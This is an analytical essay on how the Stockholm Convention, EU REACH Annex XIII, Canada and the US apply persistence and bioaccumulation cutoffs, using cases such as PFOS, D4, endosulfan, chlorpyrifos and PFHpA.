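Michael McLachlan, an environmental chemist at Stockholm University, thinks the criteria fit only the kind of chemical their drafters knew. In *Can the Stockholm convention address the spectrum of chemicals* (2018), he argued that the criteria produce false negatives for perfluoroalkyl acids, the group of PFAS that includes PFOS and PFOA, and a false positive for D4, a silicone ingredient.

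McLachlan's argument about the perfluoroalkyl acids starts from the purpose of the bioaccumulation criterion, which exists because scientists in the 1990s were worried about top predators and the people who eat them. Bioaccumulation can raise exposure, but a chemical can do harm without it. Perfluoroalkyl acids last extremely long in water, travel far and in some cases are toxic, yet their BCFs fall below the cutoff. McLachlan acknowledged that PFOS had been listed anyway, presumably because there was a consensus that it was dangerous, and noted that it was the only one of the 16 chemicals added by then that was very different from the original type.

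The parties have now listed PFOS, PFOA, PFHxS and the long-chain PFCAs, so none of these was a false negative in practice, which answers much of McLachlan's objection. McLachlan also treated the BCF cutoff as the whole criterion, but Annex D contains two alternatives to it, so the committee did not have to bend the criterion for PFOS. His objection is sound against a strict BCF cutoff of 5,000 but much weaker against the criterion the negotiators wrote.

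He raised a harder case in connection with PFOA. When people are exposed to a chemical mainly through drinking water, its behaviour in fish and food webs is irrelevant. If a person drinks 1 microgram of a chemical a day and the body takes three years to eliminate half of it, the amount in the body eventually settles at about 1,600 micrograms. If the body takes one day to eliminate half, the amount settles at about 1.4 micrograms. A chemical eliminated that quickly has to be far more toxic, or far more abundant, to do the same damage. But if it never breaks down in groundwater, people will go on drinking it, and the 1.4 micrograms will remain in their bodies.

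McLachlan would waive the bioaccumulation criterion for such a chemical. The committee might not need to waive it, since high toxicity is among the "other reasons for concern". But members could reply that toxicity alone is not evidence of bioaccumulation. The PFOS decision would not contradict that, because the committee also had monitoring data and evidence of slow elimination. To protect drinking water, Germany's environment agency has instead proposed replacing bioaccumulation with mobility, the ease with which a chemical moves through water.

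The PFOS listing also came late. The monitoring data that supported it existed because the chemical was already in polar bears. Its main manufacturer, 3M, made an estimated 13,670 tonnes of the parent compound between 1985 and 2002, and had announced a phase-out in 2000, five years before the committee met. A regulator assessing a similar chemical before it goes on sale would have no such monitoring data, and with only the fish test would probably conclude that the chemical does not build up. Studies of how quickly rats eliminate it could reveal the problem if somebody asked for them.

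D4 (octamethylcyclotetrasiloxane) is an ingredient in silicones and personal care products, and its properties look like those of a POP. Its half-life in sediment is 242 to 365 days, and its BCF is 12,400. Winter air concentrations in Svalbard, in the Arctic, are similar to those in southern Sweden. It harms fish and water fleas at concentrations above 5 micrograms per litre.

McLachlan countered with a computer model by Xu and Wania, who compared D4 with PCB 180, a typical older POP. They assumed that the world released a million kilograms of each into the air every year for 30 years. In the model, about 200,000 kg of PCB 180 ended up in the Arctic, compared with about half a kilogram of D4. D4 reaches the Arctic in the air, but very little of it passes into water or soil, and what enters water breaks down with a half-life of about four days. Hardly any survives to reach the sediment, where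 it would last. D4 meets all four criteria, but in different places: transport in air, persistence in sediment, and build-up and toxicity in water.

This seems to be a flaw in separate tests, and the "or" between water, soil and sediment makes it worse, because a long half-life in any one of them is enough. Annex D partly remedies this by requiring that evidence of long-range transport from monitoring or models also show a potential for transfer to a "receiving environment", and the committee could decide that D4 lacks that potential. McLachlan credits the drafters with this foresight. He also accepts that the risk profile can correct a false positive, though manufacturers face uncertainty in the meantime.

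The example calls for caution for two reasons, though neither shows that McLachlan is wrong about the Arctic. The result comes from a model of releases into air, but people also release D4 into water, where Xu and Wania found that local emissions largely determined the levels in sediment. McLachlan also disclosed research funding on siloxanes from Unilever and the silicones industry, among others, though none for this paper.

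McLachlan proposes relying less on the four criteria and more on comparing expected exposure with harmful levels, using models to estimate the exposure. Annex D already requests this comparison where possible. The approach would work well for D4, because chemists can calculate how it moves between air, water and soil. It might have worked badly for PFOS in 2005, when nobody could measure its log Kow, a usual input for such models, and much of it was coming from precursors in unknown amounts. McLachlan accepts that models, like regulations, suit some chemicals better than others. His proposal would also move more of the risk assessment forward to the stage when governments know least about exposure.

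The European Commission considered nominating D4 and two related siloxanes under the Stockholm Convention while silicone makers fought the EU's own hazard findings in court. BASA reports that the Commission has closed the proposal, so the committee has not had to decide whether D4 can exceed the cutoffs for sediment, fish and air and still fail the screening.

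## Endosulfan, chlorinated paraffins and chlorpyrifos: disputes over flexible criteria

In 2008, three years after it accepted PFOS, the committee failed to agree on the insecticide endosulfan and had to vote. The Stockholm Convention requires the committee to seek consensus and allows a vote only as a last resort, by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. Allan, Calabretta and Dubrova (2024) record in *Summary of the 20th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* that endosulfan needed majority votes at all three stages: screening, the risk profile and the risk management evaluation.

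India, then the largest producer of endosulfan, led the opposition to listing it and argued that the data did not meet the criteria. The committee's 2009 risk profile put the half-life in soil at 28 to 391 days, a range that falls on both sides of the six-month cutoff. That range counts endosulfan together with endosulfan sulfate, the toxic compound it turns into. If half the endosulfan in a field becomes sulfate in a month, a test that tracks only the original chemical gives a half-life of 30 days, although nearly all the toxic material may still be there.

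The BCF in fish was between 1,000 and 3,000, also below the cutoff. As with PFOS, the committee turned to the other ways of meeting the criterion, citing endosulfan's high toxicity and models of Arctic food chains in which the chemical built up in land animals such as wolves. This evidence was weaker than that for PFOS, because researchers had measured PFOS build-up in the animals themselves. The majority accepted it, and in 2011 the parties agreed to ban endosulfan, with exemptions for particular crops and pests.

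### Ten years on short-chain paraffins

Short-chain chlorinated paraffins (SCCPs) are oily mixtures that factories used as metalworking fluids and as flame retardants in rubber. They looked like a much easier case, because measured BCFs in fish ran from 1,900 to 138,000, depending on the species and the molecule, and half-lives in sediment exceeded a year. The committee passed them through screening at its second meeting, in 2006, but did not recommend listing them until its twelfth, in 2016.

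The delay came at the risk profile stage. Researchers had found SCCPs in the Arctic, but mostly at concentrations below those that harmed laboratory animals. Members who wanted to go ahead replied that Arctic animals also carry other pollutants, whose effects might add up. The committee studied these combined effects and did not adopt the risk profile until 2015. Stricter numerical cutoffs at screening would not have shortened this argument, because SCCPs would have passed them.

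The medium-chain chlorinated paraffins (MCCPs), with 14 to 17 carbon atoms, went from screening to a recommendation in less than three years. Members argued over the chlorine threshold that defined the chemical. The proposal covered mixtures containing at least 45% chlorine by weight, but Andreas Buser, the Swiss member, and Valentina Bertato, the Belgian member, objected that mixtures below 45% could still contain molecules with the properties of a POP.

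The arithmetic supports them. A 14-carbon molecule with four chlorine atoms is about 42% chlorine, and one with five is about 48%. A mixture of two parts of the first to one part of the second averages 44%, so it would escape the ban even though a third of it is above the 45% cutoff. A manufacturer could avoid the ban by adding slightly less chlorine. Xuezhi Xiao, the Chinese member, made the fair procedural point that the committee had reviewed only mixtures at or above 45%, and he did not think it should widen the proposal at the last stage.

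Allan and colleagues report that, as a compromise, the committee kept the 45% figure but also listed the individual molecules it had identified as POPs. It recommended that these molecules make up no more than 3% of any other mixture, with a five-year grace period for products below 45% chlorine. The 3% limit is a poor measure of danger. Kazuhide Kimbara, the Japanese member, explained a year later that it reflected what production processes could achieve.

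### Chlorpyrifos in hot and cold places

The European Union proposed the insecticide chlorpyrifos in 2021, and it passed the committee's screening in January 2022. Most fish tests gave a BCF below 5,000, so the case for bioaccumulation again relied on the chemical's high toxicity. Reported half-lives in soil ranged from a few days to about four years.

India argued that chlorpyrifos breaks down quickly in a hot climate. It was probably right about Indian fields, because heat speeds up both microbial activity and chemical reactions. If each drop of 10 degrees multiplies a pesticide's half-life by 2.5, a typical figure for pesticides in soil, then a half-life of 20 days at 30°C becomes 50 days at 20°C.

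| Temperature | Half-life | Share left after 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30°C | 20 days | 0.2% |
| 20°C | 50 days | 8% |
| 10°C | 125 days | 37% |
| 0°C | 312 days | 67% |

The same chemical's half-life can be far below the six-month cutoff in a warm field and far above it in near-freezing soil. Annex D does not specify a temperature, so a committee member could cite either figure. Acidity, sunlight and the amount applied also affect the half-life. EU regulators deal with part of the problem by converting laboratory results to a fixed reference temperature, but the Stockholm committee has to debate which figures to use.

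Fast disappearance from a hot field is also ambiguous, because some of the chemical evaporates instead of breaking down. The vapor can travel on the wind and settle somewhere colder, where it lasts longer. At the committee's 2024 meeting, observers from IPEN and Pesticide Action Network North America described chlorpyrifos contamination in the Arctic, including in the traditional foods of Indigenous peoples. India's observation and the Arctic findings can therefore both be true, but the cold half-life seems more relevant to a treaty about pollution that travels. India's objection still matters, because a global ban costs farmers in hot countries as much as anyone.

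In September 2022 some members questioned how severe the adverse effects were, for which Annex D sets no cutoff. This dispute, rather than one over persistence, delayed the review, and the committee did not adopt the risk profile until October 2023.

By 2024 the dispute had shifted to exemptions. Forty-two countries had already banned chlorpyrifos, and seven committee members wanted a ban with no exemptions because alternatives existed for every use. A Chinese observer replied that the alternatives cost three to four times as much and worked less well. The committee recommended a ban with exemptions for locusts, cattle ticks, borers and termites in buildings, and certain pests of rice, citrus, peanuts and sugarcane. Joswa Aoudou of Cameroon had also asked for an exemption for cotton, but the committee refused on the ground that affordable alternatives existed.

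The parties listed chlorpyrifos in 2025 with 22 exemptions and also added exemptions for the other two chemicals on the agenda. Dubrova and Allan (2025), in *Summary of the 21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*, report that the committee had either never heard of most of the added uses or had judged the exemptions unnecessary. A South African observer complained that the conference seemed to have undone the committee's work. Timo Seppälä, the Finnish member, explained the additions more charitably, saying that several countries had looked into their own uses only after the committee had finished and that some industries, such as defence, had not supplied information.

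### Whether plastic counts as transport

UV-328 protects plastics and coatings from sunlight. Its calculated half-life in air is under two days, so Switzerland, which proposed listing it, could not rely on the air cutoff. Annex D also accepts monitoring data showing that a chemical may have travelled by air, water or migratory species. UV-328 can cross an ocean inside drifting plastic, and seabirds that swallow the plastic can carry it further. In January 2021, members of the committee considering the proposal questioned whether this was a genuine route.

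The wording of the clause favours Switzerland, since drifting debris travels by water and seabirds migrate. The counterargument is that the long-range transport criterion is supposed to separate chemicals that spread by their nature from those that stay put. Currents can carry a plastic bottle and its additives long distances. If that is enough, almost any durable plastic additive meets the criterion, which then excludes little. But a chemical is no less harmful to a seabird because it arrived in plastic, and an additive must still persist, build up in organisms and cause harm to meet the other three criteria.

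The committee accepted that UV-328 met the criteria and agreed to write guidance on long-range transport. A year later it concluded that the chemical warranted global action, and the parties listed it in 2023. In 2025 they reopened the listing to exempt a sealant use in aerospace, and some committee members worried that this would set a precedent.

The committee also accepted plastic as a means of transport for Dechlorane Plus, a flame retardant, and the brominated dioxin profile relied on the same argument. One member, however, rejected the argument in 2025, after the committee had adopted its guidance. Earlier decisions evidently influence members but do not bind them.

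### A record without rejections

By September 2024 the parties had listed all 22 chemicals the committee had recommended, and they added three more in 2025, for a total of 25. One could take this as proof of the committee's sound judgment, since the parties include countries that make and use these chemicals and can refuse a recommendation that looks weak.

Treaty parties do not always follow their expert committee's advice. The Rotterdam Convention, which requires exporters of listed chemicals to obtain the importing country's consent, also has an expert committee. Its parties still failed again in 2022 to list four pesticides and chrysotile asbestos, which the conference had first considered in 2006, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 6–17 June 2022* (2022). But the Rotterdam Convention requires consensus to add a chemical, whereas the Stockholm parties can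 vote if consensus fails. They can also add exemptions to win over reluctant governments. A government that agrees to list chlorpyrifos with 22 exemptions has not accepted a complete ban, so the perfect record overstates how far the Stockholm parties accepted their committee's advice.

The criteria can also be read as excluding very little. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's history of the committee lists no proposal that the committee permanently rejected. Pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative, came close to rejection. The committee found in 2012 that the chemical itself did not meet all the screening criteria, but advanced it because it turns into pentachloroanisole, which did. Endosulfan and chlorpyrifos both advanced with BCFs mostly or entirely below the cutoff.

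Members tend to delay when they are unconvinced. The POPs Review Committee's *Dechlorane Plus draft risk management evaluation* notes that the chemical passed screening at the fifteenth meeting and that the committee put off its risk profile at the sixteenth. The committee also delayed SCCPs and chlorpyrifos, and all three were eventually listed.

Neither reading accounts for the proposals that governments never make. Preparing a nomination takes work, and governments have little reason to do it for a chemical they expect to fail. The siloxane D4 would have been an unusually good test, but the EU stepped back from nominating it. A committee that sees mainly strong candidates will accept nearly all of them whether its criteria are strict or loose. On balance, the second reading fits the screening stage better, because whenever a chemical missed a cutoff, the committee found a way to accept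 it anyway. This does not mean the listed chemicals are harmless. The later stages took most of the committee's time, and members asked hard questions about harm there.

### The 2025 deadlock and the 2026 agenda

The brominated dioxins, which the committee deferred in 2025, revived the old argument about SCCPs. Xiao and Amit Raj, the Indian member, wanted evidence linking the chemicals' long-range transport to harm. Dubrova and Allan report that long-standing members thought such a link nearly impossible to show, and that one could recall only a single listed POP with such evidence. The committee had normally assessed the four criteria separately and inferred that a toxic, persistent chemical that bioaccumulates and travels far will do harm where it ends up. If members now require direct proof, few future candidates are likely to pass the risk profile stage, however lenient the screening.

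The profile would probably have passed if the committee had voted, as it did on endosulfan. Fifteen members supported it and three objected. If abstentions did not count, fifteen votes would have been a two-thirds majority unless eight or more members voted against. Xiao opposed voting and rejected even a list of options as too much like a ballot. The same open criteria therefore produce different results depending on whether the committee is willing to vote. A minority can be outvoted, as India was over endosulfan, but when members insist on consensus, two or three of them can hold up a chemical for as long as they remain unconvinced.

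Supporters of the proposal saw the delay as a failure. IPEN's *Chemical Review Panel Delays Action on Highly Toxic Substances* argued that decades of strong evidence showed the chemicals were as threatening as others governments had already banned. Because of the deferral, the next Conference of the Parties, in 2027, will have no new chemical to consider, whereas every conference since 2009 has added at least one.

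The committee's agenda for September 2026 included a revised profile of the brominated dioxins and the screening of the flame retardants DBDPE and TBPH. Dubrova and Allan had already suggested that TBPH might face a difficult review. Manufacturers use it to replace brominated flame retardants banned under the convention, so members would be judging a product that companies adopted because of the committee's earlier decisions.

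## REACH Annex XIII: the EU's 2011 move from strict cutoffs to weight of evidence

The Stockholm committee could accept PFOS and endosulfan because Annex D offers other ways to meet a criterion when a chemical misses the cutoff. REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law, originally offered no such alternatives. It requires companies to register the substances they make or import. From ten tonnes a year, they must also check whether a substance is persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT) or very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB). Annex XIII sets the criteria for both.

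The original annex, part of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), was close to a pure rule. A substance was PBT "if it fulfils the criteria", and the criterion for bioaccumulation was a BCF above 2,000, measured in aquatic species. PFOS would have been hard to classify because its BCF in fish was above or below 2,000 depending on the method, and the evidence from polar bears would not have counted.

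### Same numbers, wider evidence

REACH required the European Commission to review the annex by December 2008. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 253/2011* (2011) revised the text but kept every half-life and BCF cutoff.

| Property | PBT | vPvB |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life in sea water | Over 60 days | Over 60 days |
| Half-life in fresh or estuarine water | Over 40 days | Over 60 days |
| Half-life in marine sediment | Over 180 days | Over 180 days |
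| Half-life in fresh or estuarine sediment | Over 120 days | Over 180 days |
| Half-life in soil | Over 120 days | Over 180 days |
| BCF in aquatic species | Over 2,000 | Over 5,000 |
| Toxicity | Long-term no-effect concentration for aquatic life below 0.01 mg per litre, or an EU classification for cancer, mutations, harm to reproduction or organ damage from repeated exposure | No criterion |

One long half-life is enough for persistence, as it is under the Stockholm Convention.

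The 2011 revision changed how experts use the cutoffs. They must now make a weight-of-evidence determination, comparing all relevant and available information with the cutoffs. For bioaccumulation, that information can include studies of land animals, measurements in human blood or breast milk, how fast a body eliminates the substance, and magnification along the food chain. Experts must also consider what a substance turns into, which matters for chemicals like endosulfan. Under the Commission's definition, they are to assemble all the results, whatever each one concluded on its own, and give "appropriate weight" to their quality and consistency.

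The Commission briefly explained the change in the recitals, the numbered reasons at the start of an EU law. In recital 5, it wrote that experience had shown that identifying these substances properly required using all the relevant information together. In recital 6, it added that weight of evidence matters most where applying the cutoffs to the information is "not straightforward". The Commission didn't say whose experience it meant, but this probably included experience with PFOS, since another recital mentions international work on such substances and the Stockholm parties had listed PFOS two years earlier.

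The Stockholm Convention's open clauses only widen a criterion, but the EU text does not say whether other evidence can widen or narrow one. A manufacturer can therefore argue that field data showing no build-up should outweigh a high bioconcentration factor (BCF). An opponent can reply that, under the same annex, a substance fulfils the bioaccumulation criterion when its BCF is above 2,000. EU courts have since had to decide how binding the numerical cutoffs are.

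A mistake also has more serious consequences here than at the Stockholm screening stage. Under REACH, a chemical only has to meet the criteria to be identified as a "substance of very high concern" and go on the Candidate List, from which the Commission can choose substances that companies may use only with authorisation. No committee writes a risk profile between these steps, so the case for lenient screening is weaker.

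### How assessors reach a determination

The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA), which runs the system, describes the procedure for companies in its *Guidance on Information Requirements and Chemical Safety Assessment* (2017). Authorities weigh the same kinds of evidence when they propose a substance for the list.

Assessors first gather existing data, usually starting with cheap screening tests. If microbes break down at least 60% or 70% of a substance within 28 days, depending on how the laboratory measures the loss, it is not persistent and the assessment can normally stop. A substance with a log Kow of 4.5 or less is normally considered not to build up in aquatic life, though the guidance makes an exception for chemicals that bind to proteins. For air-breathing animals, a separate screen combines log Kow with a measure of how the substance divides between octanol and air. Screening results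 can clear a substance or raise suspicion, but they are normally not enough to identify it as PBT. When more tests are necessary, assessors examine persistence first, then bioaccumulation, then toxicity, partly to avoid unnecessary animal testing.

They then rate each study for reliability and relevance. Reliability is how well the researchers did the work, and assessors commonly score it from 1 (no significant flaws) to 4 (too little detail to judge). Relevance is whether the result bears on the question. A fish test can be highly reliable but have little relevance to a chemical that mainly builds up in mammals. ECHA gives valid BCF tests the most weight, but only for substances where build-up in aquatic life is relevant.

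The assessor must also check that the evidence is consistent. No single result may settle a criterion by itself, and if the BCF conflicts with other data, the assessor has to work out why. The same applies to persistence. In ECHA's *Integrated testing strategy for persistency*, the last step before a conclusion is to look for conflicting monitoring data, such as significant concentrations in a remote and unpolluted place. If such data exist, a short laboratory half-life would need explaining.

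A BCF is easy to compare with the cutoffs, but other evidence is much harder to compare. For example, Annex XIII has no cutoff for how long a chemical stays in a pig's blood, so an expert has to decide which blood half-life is as worrying as a BCF of 5,000.

The assessor reaches one of three conclusions: the substance meets the criteria, it does not, or the evidence is insufficient. If the evidence is insufficient, a company must produce more data or, if it can meet strict conditions on exposure, treat the substance as if it were PBT. On the Stockholm committee, by contrast, insufficient evidence tends to cause delay, because nobody has to run the missing test.

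### PFHpA: absent from fish, slow to leave people

Perfluoroheptanoic acid (PFHpA) is a PFAS with one carbon atom fewer than PFOA. The Dutch authorities proposed it as a substance of very high concern in 2022, and the campaign group HEAL (2022) supported the proposal. ECHA's committee of experts from national authorities explained its reasoning that November in the *Member State Committee Support Document for Identification of Perfluoroheptanoic Acid* (2022).

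The committee had no persistence test of PFHpA, so it had no half-life to compare with the cutoffs. It concluded that PFHpA was very persistent based on the strength of the carbon-fluorine bond, read-across from PFOA and other close relatives that hardly break down, and the discovery of PFHpA in the Arctic and Antarctic. Few chemists would dispute this, since its shorter- and longer-chain relatives also hardly break down.

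Toxicity needed no weighing either. The EU had already classified PFHpA as toxic to reproduction, which meets the criterion automatically.

Bioaccumulation was difficult to demonstrate. In the one fish study, researchers could not detect PFHpA in rainbow trout kept in contaminated water for 12 days. Its BCF must therefore have been below that of PFOA in the same experiment, which was 4 in the carcass and 27 in the blood. The cutoff was 2,000. Field studies of aquatic food webs found bioaccumulation factors under 500 and no sign of magnification, although they included few air-breathing predators. Rats eliminated half of the chemical in less than a day.

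The results were different in pigs. Researchers gave them contaminated feed for three weeks and estimated half-lives of about 10 to 500 days in individual animals, with a geometric mean of 74 days. The biomagnification factor was 2.7 for the whole pig. These results were partly calculated, because the researchers assumed how much urine the pigs produced and did not analyse the head, skin or bones. The committee judged that these gaps had more likely led to an underestimate than an overestimate.

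For people, the committee's benchmark was the half-life at which a chemical becomes more concentrated in the body than in food. Suppose a person eats a fraction *f* of their body weight each day and absorbs all the chemical in the food. If the half-life is *T* days, the body loses a fraction 0.693/*T* of its load each day. Intake and loss balance when the concentration in the body is *f* × *T* / 0.693 times the concentration in the food. Someone who weighs 70 kg and eats 700 g a day has an *f* of 0.01, so the ratio reaches 1 at a half-life of about 70 days. Dutch survey data put average intake nearer 1 kg a day, which lowers the benchmark to about 50 days. At 1.6 kg a day, it is about 30 days.

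| Half-life in the body | Ratio at 0.7 kg of food a day | Ratio at 1 kg | Ratio at 1.6 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 76 days | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 300 days | 4.3 | 6.2 | 9.9 |

The committee concluded that the average human half-life of PFHpA was "at least 76 days", above even the strictest benchmark. That figure matches the arithmetic mean for six ski technicians who had breathed in fluorinated wax and had their blood tested between seasons. One of the six had a half-life of 10 days and an odd pattern for other PFAS too. The geometric mean, which the committee had used for the pigs, is 60 days with this technician and 86 without. At 60 days, PFHpA would exceed the 50-day benchmark but not the 70-day one.

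The other human studies mostly support the committee. PFHpA had a half-life of about 220 days in thirteen Norwegian ski waxers. In 43 Chinese residents the average half-lives were over a year, but researchers estimated these from the ratio of PFHpA in urine to PFHpA in blood, which can overstate the half-life because it leaves out other routes of elimination. In seventeen workers at a Swedish airport with contaminated drinking water, the average was 90 days and the median 65. Overall, the evidence favours build-up in people, though the margin depends on the study and on how much people eat.

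The committee went further and called PFHpA *very* bioaccumulative, reasoning that any chemical that becomes more concentrated from food to body deserves the label. Annex XIII does not equate the two, but the committee pointed to the Stockholm committee, which had accepted PFOA's long half-life in people as being of similar concern to a BCF above 5,000. Oddly, PFHpA now has a stronger label than PFOA, which the EU identified in 2013 as PBT but not vPvB, even though PFOA is the stronger accumulator and pigs take about three times as long to eliminate it. The labels differ because the experts' view of blood half-lives changed between the two decisions.

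PFHpA would have joined the Candidate List even without that step, because it also qualified as toxic to reproduction and as a threat to drinking water.

PFHpA is one of about twenty entries in ECHA's *Weight-of-evidence in PBT assessment* (2023), a list of substances that the EU identified through complex assessments. BCPS had a BCF in fish of only 82, under 2% of the vPvB cutoff, but field studies found that its concentration rises from fish to guillemots, cormorants and seals. Pyrene, a combustion by-product, had a BCF below 2,000 in fish and above 5,000 in molluscs and crustaceans, so the experts had to choose between species rather than between kinds of evidence. The list also includes TBPH, the flame retardant on the Stockholm committee's agenda for September 2026. The list can't be used to estimate how often weighing the evidence clears a substance, because every entry comes from the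 Candidate List.

### What makes a weighing checkable

In 2005 the American epidemiologist Douglas Weed reviewed how scientific papers used the phrase "weight of evidence" and found that many did not define it. Some authors used it as a metaphor for a collection of studies, others to mean an established method such as a systematic review, and a few to mean a numerical weighting. Weed recommended that anyone using the phrase describe the method behind it.

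The 2011 annex only partly meets that request. It lists the evidence that experts must consider, but "appropriate weight" leaves them to decide how much each item counts. Diver found the same weakness in lists of factors. ECHA's own staff listed "What is meant by WoE by expert judgement?" among the guidance issues to work on. Cefic-LRI (2022), the research programme of the European chemical industry, noted that degradation data vary widely and that assessors need guidance on rating studies and using weight of evidence. Industry has an interest in tighter procedures because they give companies more to contest, but the regulator's staff had the same complaint.

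Two official documents divide weight-of-evidence assessment into stages. The European Food Safety Authority's 2017 guidance has assessors group the evidence into lines, weigh each for reliability, relevance and consistency, and then integrate them. The OECD's 2019 principles start a step earlier, with a clear statement of the question or hypothesis. These stages let an outsider check whether the assessors left out a study, rated similar studies differently or changed the question partway through. Neither document specifies how much weight a pig study should get relative to a rat study.

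Scoring systems fix it, at least in principle. For example, five lines of evidence on PFHpA could each get one point. The fish test and the data from aquatic food webs and rodents count against bioaccumulation, while the pig and human data count for it, so PFHpA falls short by three to two. If the pig and human data count double, it qualifies as bioaccumulative by four to three. The score adds no knowledge about PFHpA, but it shows which choice decided the case, and a critic can rerun the sum with other weights. A scorer can also count the same evidence twice. For example, two of the studies of ski technicians tested some of the same people.

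A statistical approach compares how likely each result would be if the chemical did build up and if it did not. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chemical has a 50% chance of building up in mammals, and that 5% of fat-soluble chemicals that build up have a BCF below 2,000, against 80% of those that don't. For a fat-soluble chemical, a BCF below 2,000 then cuts the probability of build-up to about 6%. If the shares for perfluorinated acids are 90% and 95%, the same result only cuts it to about 49%. Stating the committee's reason for discounting the trout this way lets others test it, but chemists have studied few perfluorinated acids closely enough to estimate the percentages well.

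The Persistence Assessment Tool, a free spreadsheet, can standardise part of the work by helping assessors rate the quality of degradation studies and combine them. *The Persistence Assessment Tool (PAT)* (2025), a poster by Ricardo, the consultancy behind the tool, reports that ECHA's newer guidance names the tool but that its method still needs wider agreement. The tool covers only persistence, whereas the hard judgments on PFHpA were about bioaccumulation.

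Publishing the full reasoning may matter more than any of these formats. The committee's document on PFHpA lists the chemical's half-life in each ski technician, so a reader can see that 76 days is an arithmetic mean. It also gives the longest human half-life as 3.3 years in the summary and 5.1 years in the body, an inconsistency that only a reader with the whole document could catch. Britain's Health and Safety Executive could use the EU committee's studies in its independent assessment of PFHpA.

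### The newer hazard classes and the state of REACH in 2026

Moermond, Janssen and colleagues (2012), in *PBT assessment using the revised annex XIII of REACH*, found that EU laws on medicines, pesticides and other products used different PBT criteria, or none, and described weight of evidence differently. Delegated Regulation 2023/707 narrowed one of these gaps by adding PBT and vPvB as hazard classes to the EU's law on classifying and labelling chemicals, which applies regardless of tonnage. After consulting ECHA's PBT expert group, the European Commission carried over both the cutoffs and the weight-of-evidence determination from Annex XIII. The main addition is that hormone disruption can now meet the toxicity criterion.

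The same regulation created classes for persistent, mobile and toxic substances. Germany's environment agency had wanted to use mobility to protect drinking water. Mobility is measured by log Koc, which describes how a chemical divides between water and the organic carbon in soil. A chemical with a value below 3 counts as mobile, and one below 2 as very mobile. PFHpA has a log Koc of about 1.7. In 2022 the committee had to argue PFHpA's threat to drinking water under a catch-all clause for substances of "equivalent" concern, but the mobility part of that argument now has a numerical cutoff.

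REACH has changed little, and The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026) reported in August that no major changes to the law were likely soon. The European Parliament's *Chemicals* (2026) announced a deal in June on a separate package to simplify chemical rules on labelling, cosmetics and fertilisers, and Dobler's *Chemikalien-Omnibus* (2026) reported the Council's final approval in November. The package gives companies 15 months instead of six to update labels but does not change the Annex XIII criteria.

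## One substance, four sets of cutoffs: Stockholm, the EU, Canada and the United States

Governments outside the EU test chemicals for the same properties but use different cutoffs, so two agencies can accept the same laboratory result and still disagree about whether a chemical is persistent.

Canada's cutoffs are in its *Persistence and Bioaccumulation Regulations* (2000), which are still in force. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has more than one set. Its *Category for Persistent, Bioaccumulative, and Toxic New Chemical Substances* (1999) has two tiers of cutoffs for chemicals that companies want to start selling. Its *Persistent Bioaccumulative Toxic (PBT) Chemicals* (1999) has cutoffs for the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database in which factories report their pollution.

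| Regime | Half-life in water | In soil | In sediment | In air | Build-up in aquatic life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | Over 2 months | Over 6 months | Over 6 months | Over 2 days (for transport, not persistence) | BCF or bioaccumulation factor over 5,000; without such data, log Kow over 5 |
| REACH, PBT | Over 40 days (60 in the sea) | Over 120 days | Over 120 days (180 in the sea) | None | BCF over 2,000 |
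| REACH, vPvB | Over 60 days | Over 180 days | Over 180 days | None | BCF over 5,000 |
| Canada | 182 days or more | 182 days or more | 365 days or more | 2 days or more, or travel by air to a remote area | Bioaccumulation factor of 5,000 or more; failing that, BCF of 5,000; failing that, log Kow of 5 |
| US new chemicals, lower tier | Over 2 months | Over 2 months | Over 2 months | None | BCF or bioaccumulation factor of 1,000 or more |
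| US new chemicals, upper tier | Over 6 months | Over 6 months | Over 6 months | None | BCF or bioaccumulation factor of 5,000 or more |
| US release inventory | 2 months | 2 months | 2 months | 2 days | BCF or bioaccumulation factor of 1,000 or more |

The regimes also differ in how many properties a chemical must have. Stockholm requires all four of its criteria. REACH requires persistence, bioaccumulation and toxicity for PBT, but only persistence and bioaccumulation, at stricter cutoffs, for vPvB. EPA rates each of the three properties from 1 to 3 and requires all three before it calls a new chemical PBT. EPA gave the example of a surfactant that rates 3 for persistence and toxicity but 1 for bioaccumulation, because its BCF is below 1,000. Such a chemical is not PBT, but EPA can still restrict it on other grounds. Based on some of its fish tests, PFOS would have received the same ratings.

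Canada's criteria for assessing a substance are looser than its criteria for virtually eliminating one. Canada Gazette's *Persistence and Bioaccumulation Regulations* (1999) explains that the Canadian Environmental Protection Act gave officials seven years to sort more than 23,000 substances, most of which nobody had ever assessed. A substance went on to a screening assessment if it was inherently toxic and either persistent or bioaccumulative. Ministers had to propose virtual elimination only if a substance was toxic, both persistent and bioaccumulative, and present in the environment mainly because of human activity.

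### The same chemical under each regime

Suppose a chemical has a half-life of 150 days in soil and 170 days in freshwater sediment, and a BCF of 3,000.

| Regime | Persistent? | Bioaccumulative? | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | No | No | Fails screening unless the committee accepts other evidence |
| REACH, PBT | Yes | Yes | PBT if also toxic |
| REACH, vPvB | No | No | Not vPvB |
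| Canada | No | No | No screening assessment on these figures |
| US new chemicals, lower tier | Yes | Yes | Sale possible, with limits on release and further testing |
| US new chemicals, upper tier | No | No | No ban while tests are under way |
| US release inventory | Yes | Yes | If on the toxic list, factories report from 100 pounds a year, not 10,000 or 25,000 |

The United States has a further test for some chemicals already on the market. Section 6(h) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, which Congress added in 2016, required EPA to act quickly on chemicals that scored high on either persistence or bioaccumulation and at least moderate on the other. If the boundaries between low, moderate and high are those of the 1999 tiers, this chemical scores moderate on both and does not meet the test.

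If the half-life in sediment were 190 days, the chemical would be persistent under Stockholm and very persistent under REACH, but it would not meet Canada's sediment cutoff of 365 days.

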